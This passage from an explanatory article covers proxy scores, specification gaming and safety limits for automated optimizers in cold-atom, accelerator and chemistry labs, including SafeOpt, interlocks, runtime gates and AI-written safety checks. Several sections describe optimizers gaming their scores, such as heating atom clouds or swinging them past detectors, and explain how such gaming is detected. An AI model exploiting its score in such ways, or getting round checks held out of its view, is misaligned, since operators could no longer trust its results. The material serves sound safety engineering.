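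The score was the difference between the circuit's average output voltage for one tone and for the other. The measuring electronics responded slightly differently to the two tones, so a useless circuit that copied its input to its output could score above zero, and the search got stuck on such circuits. Thompson corrected this by rescaling the two readings, using factors that differ by less than 1 per cent, so that copying scored zero.

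By about generation 4,100, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. Only 32 cells mattered. Some of them had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit got worse when Thompson held them at a constant value. These cells probably influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, effects that designers of digital circuits try to avoid.

The circuit worked perfectly only within the 10-degree temperature range the chip had been exposed to during the search. When Thompson moved the best configuration to another region of the same chip, its performance fell by about 7 per cent. A different member of the final population came within 0.1 per cent of perfect in the new region, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

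The circuit did distinguish the tones, so it would be unfair to call this cheating. But an engineer would want it to work on any chip of that model, and it had been scored on only one. Thompson proposed changing the score by testing every configuration on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, but did not promise that this would work.

### Building the score

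A team first has to choose a proxy for the result it wants. The proxy must be quick to measure, and it must still give a sensible number when the result is poor, as most early results are. In *Applying machine learning optimization methods to the production of a quantum gas*, an Oxford group counted the atoms in a small circle at the centre of the expanded cloud, where a condensate ends up. Fitting a curve to the whole image would have measured the condensate more directly, but such fits fail on faint clouds and can mislead the search. The group checked that the count rose with the fitted phase-space density as evaporation proceeded.

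A proxy can work in one part of a search and fail in another. The MIT team in *Machine-learning-accelerated Bose-Einstein condensation* tried to minimize

C ∝ −f · OD³ · N^(α − 9/5)

where OD is the cloud's peak optical depth, N is the number of atoms, α is a number the team chooses and f is a correction for nearly empty images. With α = −1/5, the score for a warm cloud follows its phase-space density, which is what cooling should increase. For a pure condensate, the same formula gives a worse score to a larger condensate. The team often used −1/5 for the early stages and switched to 0.5 for the full sequence.

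The next decision is what to hold fixed, which should include anything that can change the reading without changing the result. In every trial, the MIT team brought the trapping beams to the same power before releasing the atoms for their picture. They removed this step from the finished sequence. That is reasonable, but the final procedure is then slightly different from the one the software scored, so someone has to measure it again.

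The goal should also penalize side effects. *Approaching the adiabatic timescale with machine-learning* (Henson, Shin and colleagues, 2018) has the best examples, which, unlike the one about the trap's lens, actually happened. The group wanted to move a helium condensate 9 millimetres while loosening its trap, as quickly as possible and without leaving the atoms sloshing. When they penalized only the sloshing, the algorithm tended to heat the cloud, because sloshing soon dies away in a hot cloud. So the group added a penalty that rises steeply once the cloud is wider than 4 millimetres.

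The software also found motions so large that the atoms only occasionally swept across the detector, which could make the score falsely good. The group therefore added another penalty for swings of more than 47 millimetres, the size of the detector's low-noise region. Even with this penalty, when they used the score to damp a sloshing cloud, motion along one axis fell from 14.2 to 2.8 millimetres but rose along another from 3.2 to 4.0. Henson and colleagues think the algorithm had shifted some of the motion to lower the total. The energy of the motion still fell eightfold, so the shift was probably worthwhile.

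At least one measurement should stay hidden from the optimizer. The trap's absorption curve is a good example, because it was slower to measure than the score and closer to the real goal. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026) reviews methods that screen candidates with a cheap proxy and save the expensive test for promising ones. This can narrow the gap between the score and the real goal, but the expensive test then becomes part of the objective and no longer works as an outside check. The same thing happens if a team keeps repeating the search until the withheld measurement looks good. The team is then optimizing against that measurement and needs another one that it hasn't used.

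Finally, the team has to decide what score a failed run gets. Scoring an almost empty image as if it were a normal one can be disastrous. In the MIT formula with α = 0.5, the number of atoms has an exponent of −1.3, so without the correction f a speck of noise in an empty picture could get an excellent score. The correction is

f = 2 / (e^(N₁/N) + 1)

where N₁ is close to the smallest number of atoms the camera can detect. It is nearly 1 for a large cloud and falls to 0 as the atoms disappear. Henson and colleagues used a simpler rule and reported a failure to the software whenever they detected fewer than 2,500 atoms.

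Leaving out failed runs wastes information that the software could use to learn which settings to avoid. Wakabayashi, Otsuka and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian optimization with experimental failure for high-throughput materials growth*, compared several ways of scoring failures on two simulated problems. A fixed penalty worked well only if someone had picked the right number, which was different for each problem. Their alternative, floor padding, gives a failed run the worst value seen so far. It made quick early progress on both problems without tuning, though the best fixed penalty finished ahead on one of them.

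They then used floor padding to grow films of a metallic oxide. The score was the ratio of the film's electrical resistivity at room temperature to that at 4 kelvin, which is higher for purer films. One of the five starting recipes failed to form the material, so they gave it 13.1, the lowest score among the other four. After 35 growth runs, the best film reached 80.1, a record for films stretched in this way. Floor padding suits failures that only waste a run. It doesn't protect against dangerous settings, because it gives a ruined sample and a ruined furnace the same score.

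### One score or several

A single score makes it easy to compare two procedures, and it forces the team to state its trade-offs before it sees the results. In the MIT formula, larger values of α gave more atoms, and smaller ones gave purer condensates with fewer atoms. The team considered 0.5 a reasonable compromise, and others who may disagree can see that choice.

The drawback is that a search at a single value of α doesn't show how much of one quantity must be given up to improve another, so the MIT team had to run separate optimizations at several values. Multi-objective methods look for the whole Pareto front, the set of procedures in which no quantity can improve without another getting worse, and people choose from it afterwards. Wakabayashi and Otsuka say this often suits competing requirements better than a combined score. Heating a thin film, for example, can improve its crystal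 structure but roughen its surface, and a team may not know in advance how much roughness it can accept. But each run then needs more measurements, and each measurement is another proxy with its own gap from what the team wants.

A common compromise is to optimize one quantity and set a minimum for another. The Oxford group did this when they wanted the coldest possible gas, because scoring temperature alone can leave too few atoms. They scored temperature only when more than 5,000 atoms remained, and otherwise scored the number of atoms. The search produced a cloud of about 6,500 atoms at 37 billionths of a degree above absolute zero, whereas a search for the most atoms had produced 450,000 at 69 billionths. The search for the coldest gas lost nearly all the atoms above the minimum, so a team should set the minimum at a level it would be happy with.

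A minimum can also be too weakly enforced. When the Oxford group rewarded speed and set a target of 100,000 atoms, the sequence shortened from 58 seconds to 46, but the condensate had 96,000 atoms. The shortfall is small and could be noise, but the score allowed it because a faster sequence could make up for missing atoms.

### How gaming shows itself

The clearest sign is that the proxy and the withheld measurement move apart. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* writes this as

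Ĵ(t+1) > Ĵ(t) while J(t+1) < J(t)

where t counts the steps of the search. To see it, a team has to take the withheld measurement several times during the search, and not only at the end. The pattern won't appear if the exploit was there from the start, or if it raises the proxy and leaves the real result unchanged.

It therefore helps to check the size of a change in score as well as its direction. In the trap experiment, an optical depth of 970 should absorb about 63 per cent of the scoring light. The recorded scores spanned 57 per cent from an empty trap to the best cloud, slightly less than predicted. If the cloud had been bending light past the detector, the apparent absorption should have been greater than predicted.

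A gain that vanishes on another detector is also strong evidence of gaming. A larger detector would have immediately exposed the huge swings in the helium experiment. The team should change only the detector, because a real gain can also disappear on new equipment if the procedure was fitted to one device, which is why Thompson's circuit got worse.

Settings that pile up at their limits are the easiest warning sign to spot, since a reviewer can see them in the list of settings without any new measurement. They may mean that the score keeps improving in a direction where the result does not. But good procedures can also have settings at their limits. The trap's winning sequence swung between its limits, and its gain was real. Henson and colleagues also found that their best transfers seemed to throw and catch the atoms repeatedly. This resembles bang-bang control, which switches between extremes.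 Theorists have shown that it is the best solution to some problems with a limit on energy. Settings at their limits are therefore a good reason to ask for the withheld measurement early, but not to reject the procedure.

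## Limiting what the optimizer may try

Someone has to choose the limits on the settings an optimizer may try. In the trap experiment, the only limits were those of the equipment, which was reasonable because a bad trial wasted just ten seconds and a cloud of atoms. A bad trial on a chemical reactor or a particle accelerator can do much more harm, so the people in charge need to keep the optimizer from ever trying some settings.

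Giving dangerous settings a bad score doesn't stop the software from trying them, because it has to try them to find out that they are dangerous. *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)* (2025) describes a modelled reactor that had to stay below 480 kelvin, the point at which a second reaction can start to run away. Each breach ended the training episode and added a penalty of 100,000. The software still breached the limit at least once in both trials, and in one trial repeated breaches led to better final performance.

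### Ranges, rates and distances

The simplest limit is a fixed range for each setting. *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland in which software could change the current in an accelerator's focusing magnets by up to 2 amperes either way, a typical range for operators tuning by hand. Anyone, including an outsider, can understand a range and check it before the experiment runs.

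Limiting each setting to a safe range does not rule out unsafe combinations. Two heaters may each be safe at full power but overheat a flask together. A search space with 16 settings has 65,536 corners, where every setting is at one end of its range, and nobody will test them all. If people know the rule for a combination, such as a cap on total heater power, the software can check it in advance as easily as a range. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) calls this case straightforward. Preventing unsafe combinations is much harder when nobody can write the rule down.

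A rate limit restricts how quickly the equipment moves from one setting to the next. SuperKEKB, a collider in Japan, needs one because a large, sudden change can disturb the beam enough that the protection system aborts it. *Implementation and Deployment of an Injection Tuning Tool Using Bayesian Optimization* (Kato and Mitsuka, 2025) describes software that tunes how particles enter the ring. The software moves each setting by at most 0.0015 millimetres or milliradians per second, so a change of 0.012 in either unit takes about eight seconds. A rate limit gives people and monitors more time to react before the equipment reaches a dangerous setting, but it doesn't prevent the equipment from reaching one.

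A distance limit keeps each trial close to settings that have already worked. The Canberra condensate team used one they called a leash, which stopped any setting from moving more than 20 per cent of its full range from its value in the best trial so far. When Wigley and colleagues tried settings very different from the last ones, they almost always got no atoms. The software then entered the same fixed bad score each time, which left no way to work out from those scores which direction was better.

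This limit allows the optimizer at most 40 per cent of each setting's range, which with 16 settings is less than one two-millionth of the search space (0.4¹⁶). But the allowed region moves whenever a trial sets a new best, so the search can still cross a whole range in five moves.

Kato and Mitsuka used a similar idea to prevent accidents. Their software searched a small box around the current settings, running 10 starting trials and then 30 chosen by Bayesian optimization. It then centred a new box on the best result and repeated the process, always within a wider range that they considered safe. They relied on the operators' experience that a stable beam doesn't suddenly fail after a small enough change.

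The team tested the tool in 12 tuning sessions in late 2024, with no beam aborts. In six sessions, the share of injected particles that the ring captured rose by more than normal fluctuations could explain. In one, it rose from 54.5 to 68.4 per cent, which let the collider run at a record beam current. The safety record is encouraging but short. If each session had a one-in-five chance of an abort, 12 clean sessions would still happen about 7 per cent of the time. The team had also started with only three settings, chosen partly because they posed relatively little risk to the equipment.

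### Letting the software extend its own limits

A fixed limit on how far the optimizer may move ignores that some directions are more dangerous than others. Safe Bayesian optimization instead adjusts the limit as measurements come in. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) explains that this method requires every trial to meet the safety conditions with high probability, including trials made only to explore. Ordinary constrained optimization requires only the final answer to be safe.

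The best-known method is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. Their version keeps a reward above a minimum. For a hazard such as temperature, which has to stay at or below a limit h, the same steps look like this:

1. People supply at least one setting that they already know is safe. This is the first safe set.
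2. After each trial, a Gaussian process gives every setting X a predicted hazard μ(X) and a standard deviation σ(X). The software calculates an upper bound, U(X) = μ(X) + c σ(X), where a larger c means more caution.
3. A new setting X′ joins the safe set if some X already in the set satisfies U(X) + L · d(X, X′) ≤ h. Here d is the distance between the two settings, and L is the fastest the hazard can rise with distance.
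4. Within the safe set, the software lists the settings that might be the best and those whose measurement might let the set grow. It runs the most uncertain setting on either list and returns to step 2.

Suppose the limit is 80 °C, the upper bound on the temperature at a tested setting is 74 °C, and the temperature can rise by at most 2 °C per unit of distance. Every setting within 3 units then joins the safe set. Sui and colleagues also describe a variant that drops this maximum rate, L, and admits any setting whose own upper bound is within the limit.

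In the original method, the score and the safety quantity are the same. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extended the method to several separate safety quantities. A chemist needs this extension to raise the yield without raising the temperature.

SafeOpt comes with a mathematical guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, where the user picks δ, every trial in the entire search stays within the limit. After enough trials, the search also comes within a chosen tolerance of the best setting it can safely reach. This holds only if the starting settings really are safe, the hazard never changes faster than L, and the measurement noise is bounded and averages zero. The user must also supply a number B that caps how sharply the hazard can vary (formally, a bound on its squared norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space). The proof then uses

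c² = 2B + 300 γ ln³(t/δ)

where t is the number of the trial and γ is the most information that t trials could give about the hazard.

This formula produces very large safety margins. Even if B is negligible and γ is only 1, c is about 360 for the hundredth trial at δ = 0.05. With a standard deviation of 3 °C, the margin is more than 1,000 °C. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) found that existing implementations instead use a fixed multiplier such as 2, 3 or 4. This lets the software work at a useful speed, but the guarantee no longer applies.

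### A limit of 80 °C

Suppose a reactor must not exceed 80 °C, and the software runs a setting only if the predicted temperature plus three standard deviations is within that limit. A setting predicted at 70 °C with a standard deviation of 3 °C passes, because the total is 79 °C. The software rejects one predicted at 72 °C with a standard deviation of 4 °C, which totals 84 °C. A rule this cautious rejects many settings that would have stayed within the limit. If the model is correct and its errors follow a bell curve, the rejected setting had about a 98 per cent chance of staying below 80 °C.

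The rule can also fail when the model is right. A setting exactly on the bound, such as 71 ± 3 °C, has a probability of 0.00135 of going over. For n independent trials like this, the chance of at least one breach is

1 − (1 − 0.00135)ⁿ

which is about 49 per cent for 500 trials. With a margin of two standard deviations, it takes only 30 trials to reach 50 per cent.

Most trials in a real search are further from the bound, so the risk should be lower. Neighbouring settings also tend to share the same prediction error, so a breach somewhere in the search is less likely, but breaches tend to come in clusters. Keeping the total risk at 5 per cent over 500 independent trials on the bound would require a multiplier of about 3.7. The software would then also refuse the setting at 70 ± 3 °C, because 70 + 3.7 × 3 is about 81 °C.

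*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* tested the shortcut in simulation. With a multiplier of 2, 2,862 of 10,000 SafeOpt runs broke the safety limit at least once. The test used one artificial function and was demanding because the limit was just below the function's average value, which made much of the range unsafe. But the software had the correct correlation length and a valid L, which a laboratory can't count on.

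Going back to the proven formula is not enough, because someone still has to supply B. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently have no reliable way to work it out from what they know about their equipment. They propose a simpler rule that admits a new setting if

measured hazard + E + L · d ≤ h

where E is the largest possible measurement error. The Gaussian process still helps choose among the admitted settings, but it no longer decides which ones are safe. If a thermometer reads 74 °C and can be wrong by 1 °C, and L is again 2 °C per unit, settings up to 2.5 units away are allowed.

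Such a rule suits discovered procedures well because a chemist may know how fast the heater can warm the flask without knowing why the recipe works. L can come from that knowledge or from a detailed simulation.

Another approach is to estimate B, the smoothness parameter for the hazard, from the trials, as *PACSBO* (2024) does. An estimate that is too high makes the search overly cautious, and one that is too low makes it unsafe. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* objects to estimating L this way because the trials that supply the estimate already have to be safe. The same objection seems to apply to B.

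### Tests on particle accelerators

Accelerators are a good place to test these methods because they have hundreds of sensors and a protection system that stops the beam when losses get too high, so a mistake usually causes a delay rather than damaging equipment. Kirschner and colleagues ran their main tests on the institute's High Intensity Proton Accelerator, whose beam carries about 1.3 megawatts.

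The optimizer tried to lower a weighted sum of about 60 readings, mostly from monitors that detect stray beam. It also had to keep 224 signals within their limits. The team rescaled each signal as

g(X) = (signal − limit) / limit

so that g must not exceed zero, and −0.1 means 10 per cent below the limit. Where a signal had a warning level as well as a shut-off level, they used the warning level. They recommend a further margin of 10 per cent and a cap on each step of 10 per cent of the allowed range.

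Searching every setting at once takes too much computing, so the software ran trials close to the best setting so far to find a promising direction, searched along a single line in that direction, and then repeated both steps.

The first test used five deliberately detuned magnets at about a twentieth of the normal beam current. Nelder-Mead triggered the protection system, which stopped the beam, at step 12, and Bayesian optimization without safety limits did the same at step 19. CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm, exceeded a warning level but didn't stop the beam. All the versions of Bayesian optimization with safety limits completed the task, and the fastest was one with capped steps.

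The second test used 16 magnets at full current. CMA-ES stopped the beam, and its run ended after 50 steps. A safe version that adjusted one magnet at a time also stopped the beam, after 110 steps. The version that worked out its own search directions completed the optimization twice without interruption.

The safe method may have failed for several reasons. The team had used an earlier configuration with no margin, and had merged all 224 signals into one by taking whichever was closest to its limit. They suspect that the merged signal changed too abruptly for the model, or that noise pushed a reading over the limit. According to the appendix to their paper, c was also only 1, so even if the model is correct, a setting exactly on that bound has about a one-in-six chance of a breach.

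So these experiments are decent evidence that safe methods interrupt the beam less often than the alternatives, though each method had only one or two runs per test. They do not test SafeOpt's guarantee, which requires a much larger c. Another test, on the institute's X-ray laser, provides even less evidence about safety because the team saw no beam losses with any method. Capping the steps did keep the X-ray output steadier, which is useful when other scientists are using the beam.

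Lübsen, Schütte and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Bayesian Optimization Algorithm for Tuning the Optical Synchronization System*, developed another version for the European XFEL, a large X-ray laser in Germany. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) applies learned limits to three connected water tanks, whose levels had to stay between 45 and 87 per cent. One level dipped to 44.8 per cent without the safety layer, but there were no violations in about 2,000 seconds with it. This is a mild test, because the dip was tiny and the unprotected search had a target of 45.2 per cent.

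Some large machines still use simple limits, such as SuperKEKB's moving box, which doesn't model the hazard. *Operational Accelerator Tuning via Model-Coupled Optics and Bayesian Steering* (Hassan, Shelbaya and colleagues, 2026) describes fixed ranges and rate limits at TRIUMF, a particle accelerator centre in Vancouver. The control system enforces these limits, so the optimizer cannot get around them.

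### How the guarantee fails

The most technical weakness is the Gaussian process's correlation length, also called its length scale. Suppose the only reading so far is a noiseless 70 °C, and the temperature typically varies by s = 10 °C across the search space. The formulas given earlier then predict 70 °C at every setting, with a standard deviation of s√(2 − 2K), where K is the similarity between that setting and the tested one.

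For a setting one unit away, a length scale of 2 gives a standard deviation of 6.7 °C and a three-sigma bound of 90 °C, so the software rejects the setting. With the same reading, a length scale of 10 gives a standard deviation of 1.4 °C and a bound of 74 °C, so the software runs it. Kirschner and colleagues give an artificial problem in which too long a length scale leads straight to an unsafe trial. They recommend plotting the settings that the model classifies as safe and having an expert review them before the search continues. The expert needs to understand the hazard but not the procedure.

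Drift is arguably a worse problem, because a model that is right when the search starts can be wrong a few hours later. If warmer cooling water raises the reactor temperature by 5 °C, the setting that passed at 79 °C should now reach 84 °C. The original SafeOpt would still treat that setting as safe, because it never removes settings from its safe set.

At SuperKEKB, the best settings change unpredictably within a few hours, and Kato and Mitsuka's model does not yet account for this. A team can guard against such drift by measuring a reference setting at regular intervals and starting the safe set over if the reading has changed.

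Some hazards depend on the order of the steps. Pouring concentrated acid into water is routine, but pouring water into concentrated acid can make it boil and spit, even if the final amounts are the same. On real equipment, one trial also often changes the conditions for the next, which Sui and colleagues assume does not happen. For example, the field of an electromagnet depends partly on its earlier currents, an effect called hysteresis. Hassan and colleagues can reset their focusing magnets, but each reset takes about two minutes, too long to repeat before every trial. A team can make the order of steps within a procedure one of the settings, but it is harder to allow for everything that happened in earlier trials.

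Finally, SafeOpt limits only what someone measures. If nobody fitted a pressure gauge, it can hold a flask below 80 °C while the pressure builds. Even 224 signals cover only the hazards that people thought of. The worst readings can also be missing from the data. The protection system stopped the proton beam before the software had recorded the measurement, so the team never learned how large the breach was.

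### What tight limits exclude

Limits can also exclude good procedures. SafeOpt can find only the best setting it can reach through other safe settings, so it will miss a better one on the far side of a dangerous region. If Tranter and colleagues had required the trap's ramps to be smooth, which would have seemed sensible, they would have ruled out the jumping sequence that worked best.

Learned limits also become harder to use as the number of settings grows. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) warns that with more than about ten settings, safe methods may have difficulty expanding the safe region at all. One reason is that SafeOpt checks a grid of settings, and every added setting multiplies the number of grid points. The same paper describes methods that allow a fixed budget of violations to speed up the search. Allowing violations is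 reasonable in a cold-atom experiment, where a failed trial loses some atoms, but unacceptable in a reactor that can injure someone.

But tighter limits do not always produce worse results. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) found in an earlier test on the institute's X-ray laser that the safety limits helped the search converge because they left less space to search. At TRIUMF, Hassan and colleagues compared a search over all 14 magnet settings in one part of the accelerator with a search over only six, after a physics model had set the other eight. They ran each search six times with each of three beams.

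| Beam | 14 settings searched: mean steps; share of beam transmitted | 6 settings searched: mean steps; share of beam transmitted |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 139; 80.3% | 25; 94.6% |
| Helium | 174; 4.7% | 29; 98.5% |
| Lithium | 120; 90.7% | 28; 94.7% |

The larger search space contains every setting in the smaller one, so in principle its optimum can't be worse, but the software had too few trials to find it. The smaller search also avoided the hysteresis caused by constantly changing the focusing magnets. The smaller search's advantage depends on a good physics model for the other eight settings, and a team looking for an unfamiliar procedure may not have one.

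When a breach could hurt someone, there is a strong case for starting with tight limits and widening them as the team collects measurements. The team can also limit the potential harm by starting at reduced power, as Kirschner and colleagues did. But success at low power doesn't prove that a method is safe at full power. CMA-ES completed the low-current test without stopping the beam, then stopped it at full current, although that test used 16 magnets instead of five. After raising the power, a team should rebuild the safe set from a setting it has tested under the new conditions.

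## Interlocks and checks the optimizer cannot override

A limit inside the search software doesn't help if that software is wrong, or if its computer freezes with the heater on. The Swiss accelerator had a separate protection system that stopped the beam regardless of which optimizer had proposed the setting. Other laboratories need similar protection, preferably in several independent layers.

Such layers suit unexplained procedures well. A switch that cuts a heater's power at 80 °C works the same way for a chemist's recipe as for a machine's, and staff can test it without understanding either recipe. But like learned limits, these layers cover only hazards that someone has thought of.

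### Six layers, from the equipment outwards

The innermost layer is the physical design of the equipment, which limits how much harm is possible without measuring anything. An enclosure contains stray light from a high-power laser, and Guo and colleagues keep the optics of their quantum processor inside a light-tight one. A light robot arm with weak motors can't hit anything very hard. A small enough amount of reactant can't overheat a flask. Suppose a flask holds 100 grams of a watery solution at 25 °C, and the reaction can release at most 20 kilojoules. Without any cooling, the temperature rises by

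ΔT = Q / (m · c) = 20,000 / (100 × 4.2) ≈ 48 °C

where Q is the heat released in joules, m is the mass in grams and c is the heat needed to warm one gram by one degree. The reaction alone takes the flask to about 73 °C, so it can't reach 80 °C. But if the optimizer may double the amount of reactant, the rise also doubles and the flask boils. Physical design usually fails in this way, when the contents change after someone has done the calculation. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, therefore also recommends relief valves and rupture disks (thin plates that burst at a set pressure) on pressure vessels, because they work even if the whole control system has failed.

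The next layer is the hardwired interlock, a circuit that cuts the power or closes a shutter without going through the computer. Opening the door of a laser enclosure closes the laser's shutter, a separate thermostat cuts power to the heater, and a switch on the gate of a robot's cage stops the motors. Each circuit responds to a single condition, which makes it dependable but narrow. The door switch does nothing about a beam burning a cable behind a closed door. Interlocks also fail when a relay sticks or someone tapes down a switch to align the laser with the door open. Cutting the power also has to leave the equipment safe. A circuit that stops the stirrer and the cooling pump along with the heater can make an overheating reaction worse.

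Controller limits are part of an instrument's own control program. A heater's controller can reject a target above 80 °C, and a robot's can cap its speed and force. These limits rely only on the instrument's own measurements. If the temperature probe slips out of the flask, it measures room air, and the controller keeps heating a flask that is already hot. An interlock connected to the same probe fails at the same moment, so the interlock needs its own probe.

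Shared causes like this can matter more than the quality of each protection. Suppose two protections each fail one time in 100. If the failures are independent, they fail together one time in 10,000. If a tenth of each protection's failures have a cause that disables both, they fail together about one time in 900.

A runtime gate is software outside the optimizer that checks each proposed action and monitors it as the equipment carries it out. It can combine readings from several instruments to stop a robot from reaching towards a flask that is too hot. It depends on its sensors and on the rules people have written. *PREVENT* (2025) warns that mobile laboratory robots' distance and force sensors don't detect small hazards such as vials, contaminated gloves or spills. A gate that relied on those sensors would let the robot drive through a spill.

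Simulated rehearsal tries the plan on a computer model of the laboratory first. It can find a danger in the middle of a plan that starts and ends safely. *Safe-SDL* describes an AI planner that proposed adding a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicted a spike to 300 °C, so the software rejected the plan. The planner's next version added the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes so that the cooling could keep up. The example gives no date, named reaction or measured temperatures, so it is weak evidence that the method works. The model has to predict the heat, but it doesn't have to explain why a recipe gives a good yield. Rehearsal is least reliable for unfamiliar chemistry.

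The outermost layer is human approval. People know things that no sensor measures, for example that a colleague is working on the laser this morning. But they are slow, and *Safe-SDL* mentions a heating technique that passes 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds, too fast for anyone to step in. Reviewers can also start approving procedures out of habit, especially if they can't follow them. A reviewer who doesn't understand why a recipe works can still check the amounts, temperatures and pressures, and should probably concentrate on those.

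The framework suggests giving a system more autonomy after it has completed a run of operations without an incident, typically hundreds. Such a run provides little evidence about rare accidents, as do SuperKEKB's 12 clean tuning sessions. If one operation in 100 caused an accident, a system would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 in a row without one.

### How often an interlock may fail

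Engineers rate protective equipment under functional-safety standards. The general one for electrical and electronic systems, IEC 61508, defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs. ISO 13849, which covers machinery such as robots, has a similar scale of performance levels from a to e. The SIL limits depend on how often the equipment has to act:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, if needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often |
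|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The difference between the two columns is important for a laboratory that runs an optimizer. Take a heater cut-out that develops a hidden fault once in 100 years on average, and that staff test once a year. When a test finds a fault, it has been there for half a year on average. The chance that the cut-out is broken at a given moment is therefore

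λT / 2 = 0.01 × 1 / 2 = 0.005

where λ is the number of faults per year and T is the time between tests in years. That is 1 in 200, which is in the SIL 2 range. If the cooling fails once every ten years, the flask overheats without protection 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 times a year, or once in 2,000 years.

Now suppose an optimizer pushes the flask to the cut-out several times a day. Once the cut-out breaks, the next such trial overheats the flask, so accidents happen about as often as faults do, once in 100 years. A fault rate of 0.01 per year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is only in the SIL 1 range. The same device now allows twenty times as many accidents because the search relies on it. (A real rating also depends on how the manufacturer designed and tested the device.)

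The outer layers should therefore stop the optimizer before it reaches the interlock. If the interlock trips, staff should find out why before the search continues, because recording the trip as one more bad score would let the search keep using up the protection.

### A gate with a safety margin

One kind of gate slows the equipment down as it approaches a limit. *Safe-SDL* uses control barrier functions for this. For a flask at temperature T with a limit of 80 °C, a simple version of the rule is

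dT/dt ≤ γ (80 − T)

The left side is how fast the flask is warming, and γ is a constant that people choose. With γ at 0.01 per second, a flask at 70 °C may warm at up to 0.1 °C per second, but one at 79 °C at only 0.01 °C per second. If a proposed action would break the rule, the software changes the action as little as possible to satisfy it.

In theory, a flask that starts below 80 °C then never exceeds it. This requires a good model of how the flask heats up, and enough cooling. If the reaction releases heat faster than the cooler can remove it, no setting satisfies the rule.

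A later design from an overlapping group combines several hazards in one number. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, describe a gate that first checks each command's units, ranges and equipment bookings. It then monitors the experiment throughout, including the long waits while something reacts or cools. The safety margin at any moment is

m = min { (T_crit − T) / s_T , (F_max − F) / s_F , (d − d_safe) / s_d }

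T is the temperature and T_crit is its limit. F is the robot's contact force and F_max is the most it may apply. d is the robot's distance from protected glassware and d_safe is the smallest distance allowed. The scales s_T, s_F and s_d convert degrees, newtons and millimetres into unitless numbers that the software can compare. The gate acts if the lowest m over a recent period falls below a fixed threshold ε > 0.

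Zhang and colleagues give no worked values, so the numbers here are invented:

| Quantity | Limit | Reading | Scale | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | at most 80 °C | 74 °C | 10 °C | 0.6 |
| Contact force | at most 20 N | 12 N | 10 N | 0.8 |
| Clearance | at least 40 mm | 48 mm | 20 mm | 0.4 |

The overall margin is the smallest of the three, 0.4. This is above ε, which is 0.2, so the experiment continues. If the arm then moves to 43 millimetres from the glassware, the clearance margin falls to 0.15 and the gate intervenes, even though all three readings are still within their limits. Taking the minimum means a cool flask can't make up for an arm that is too close.

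The scales matter as much as the limits. If the clearance scale were 10 millimetres instead of 20, the same arm position would have a margin of 0.3 and the gate would do nothing. Reviewers should ask for the reasoning behind both the scales and the limits.

If a safety reading is missing, invalid or stale, or if a device stops sending the regular signal that shows it is running, the gate blocks further actions and starts a safe response that people have set in advance. It does this even if the last calculated margin was comfortable, because conditions may have changed since then. For example, if a flask warms by 0.5 °C per second and its sensor stopped updating 12 seconds ago at 74 °C, the flask could now be at 80 °C. The acceptable age of a reading depends on how fast the hazard can change, and Zhang and colleagues say that each laboratory has to assess sampling intervals and delays on its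 own equipment.

The safe response also depends on the equipment. In one example, the heater returns to a safe temperature. But software cannot unmix two chemicals, so the design can require stricter approval for irreversible steps and forbid automatic retries.

As of October 2026, the group had built the control engine, the connections to devices and a basic log. The gate was still a proposal, the AI model meant to propose the actions was untrained, and the hardware-transfer experiments and safety statistics were still to come. The formula looks sensible, but nobody has shown how many hazards it would catch.

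The planned tests are well chosen because they introduce faults such as slips, timeouts and overheating, and count both missed hazards and unnecessary stops. A long run without accidents would be weak evidence by itself that the gate works, since there might have been no hazards for it to catch.

### Turning written rules into checks

Most laboratory safety rules are in manuals, and someone has to translate them into checks that a gate can run. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to do this. For example, the rule for hydrochloric acid forbids mixing it with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, because the two release chlorine gas. When a robot is about to pour, transfer or mix one of these chemicals, the translated check blocks the action if the destination already contains the other.

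In simulated laboratory tasks, with rules from sources the model hadn't trained on, unsafe events fell from 39.5 per cent with checks written by an untrained version of the model to 23.8 per cent with checks written by the best version. The 39.5 per cent therefore doesn't show how dangerous the robot would be without any checks. Simple text-matching rules did better than the untrained version, at 34.2 per cent. The best version's checks also stepped in unnecessarily 6.2 per cent of the time, and for only 23.1 per cent of the rules did they reproduce the exact condition that human annotators had written.

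These checks are useful as a first draft, but people should write and test the ones for serious hazards themselves. Rules that the software can't translate are a particular risk. Yang and colleagues reject or flag them, which is better than running a faulty check but leaves the hazard without a check until somebody writes one.

### Ninety days with a language-model agent

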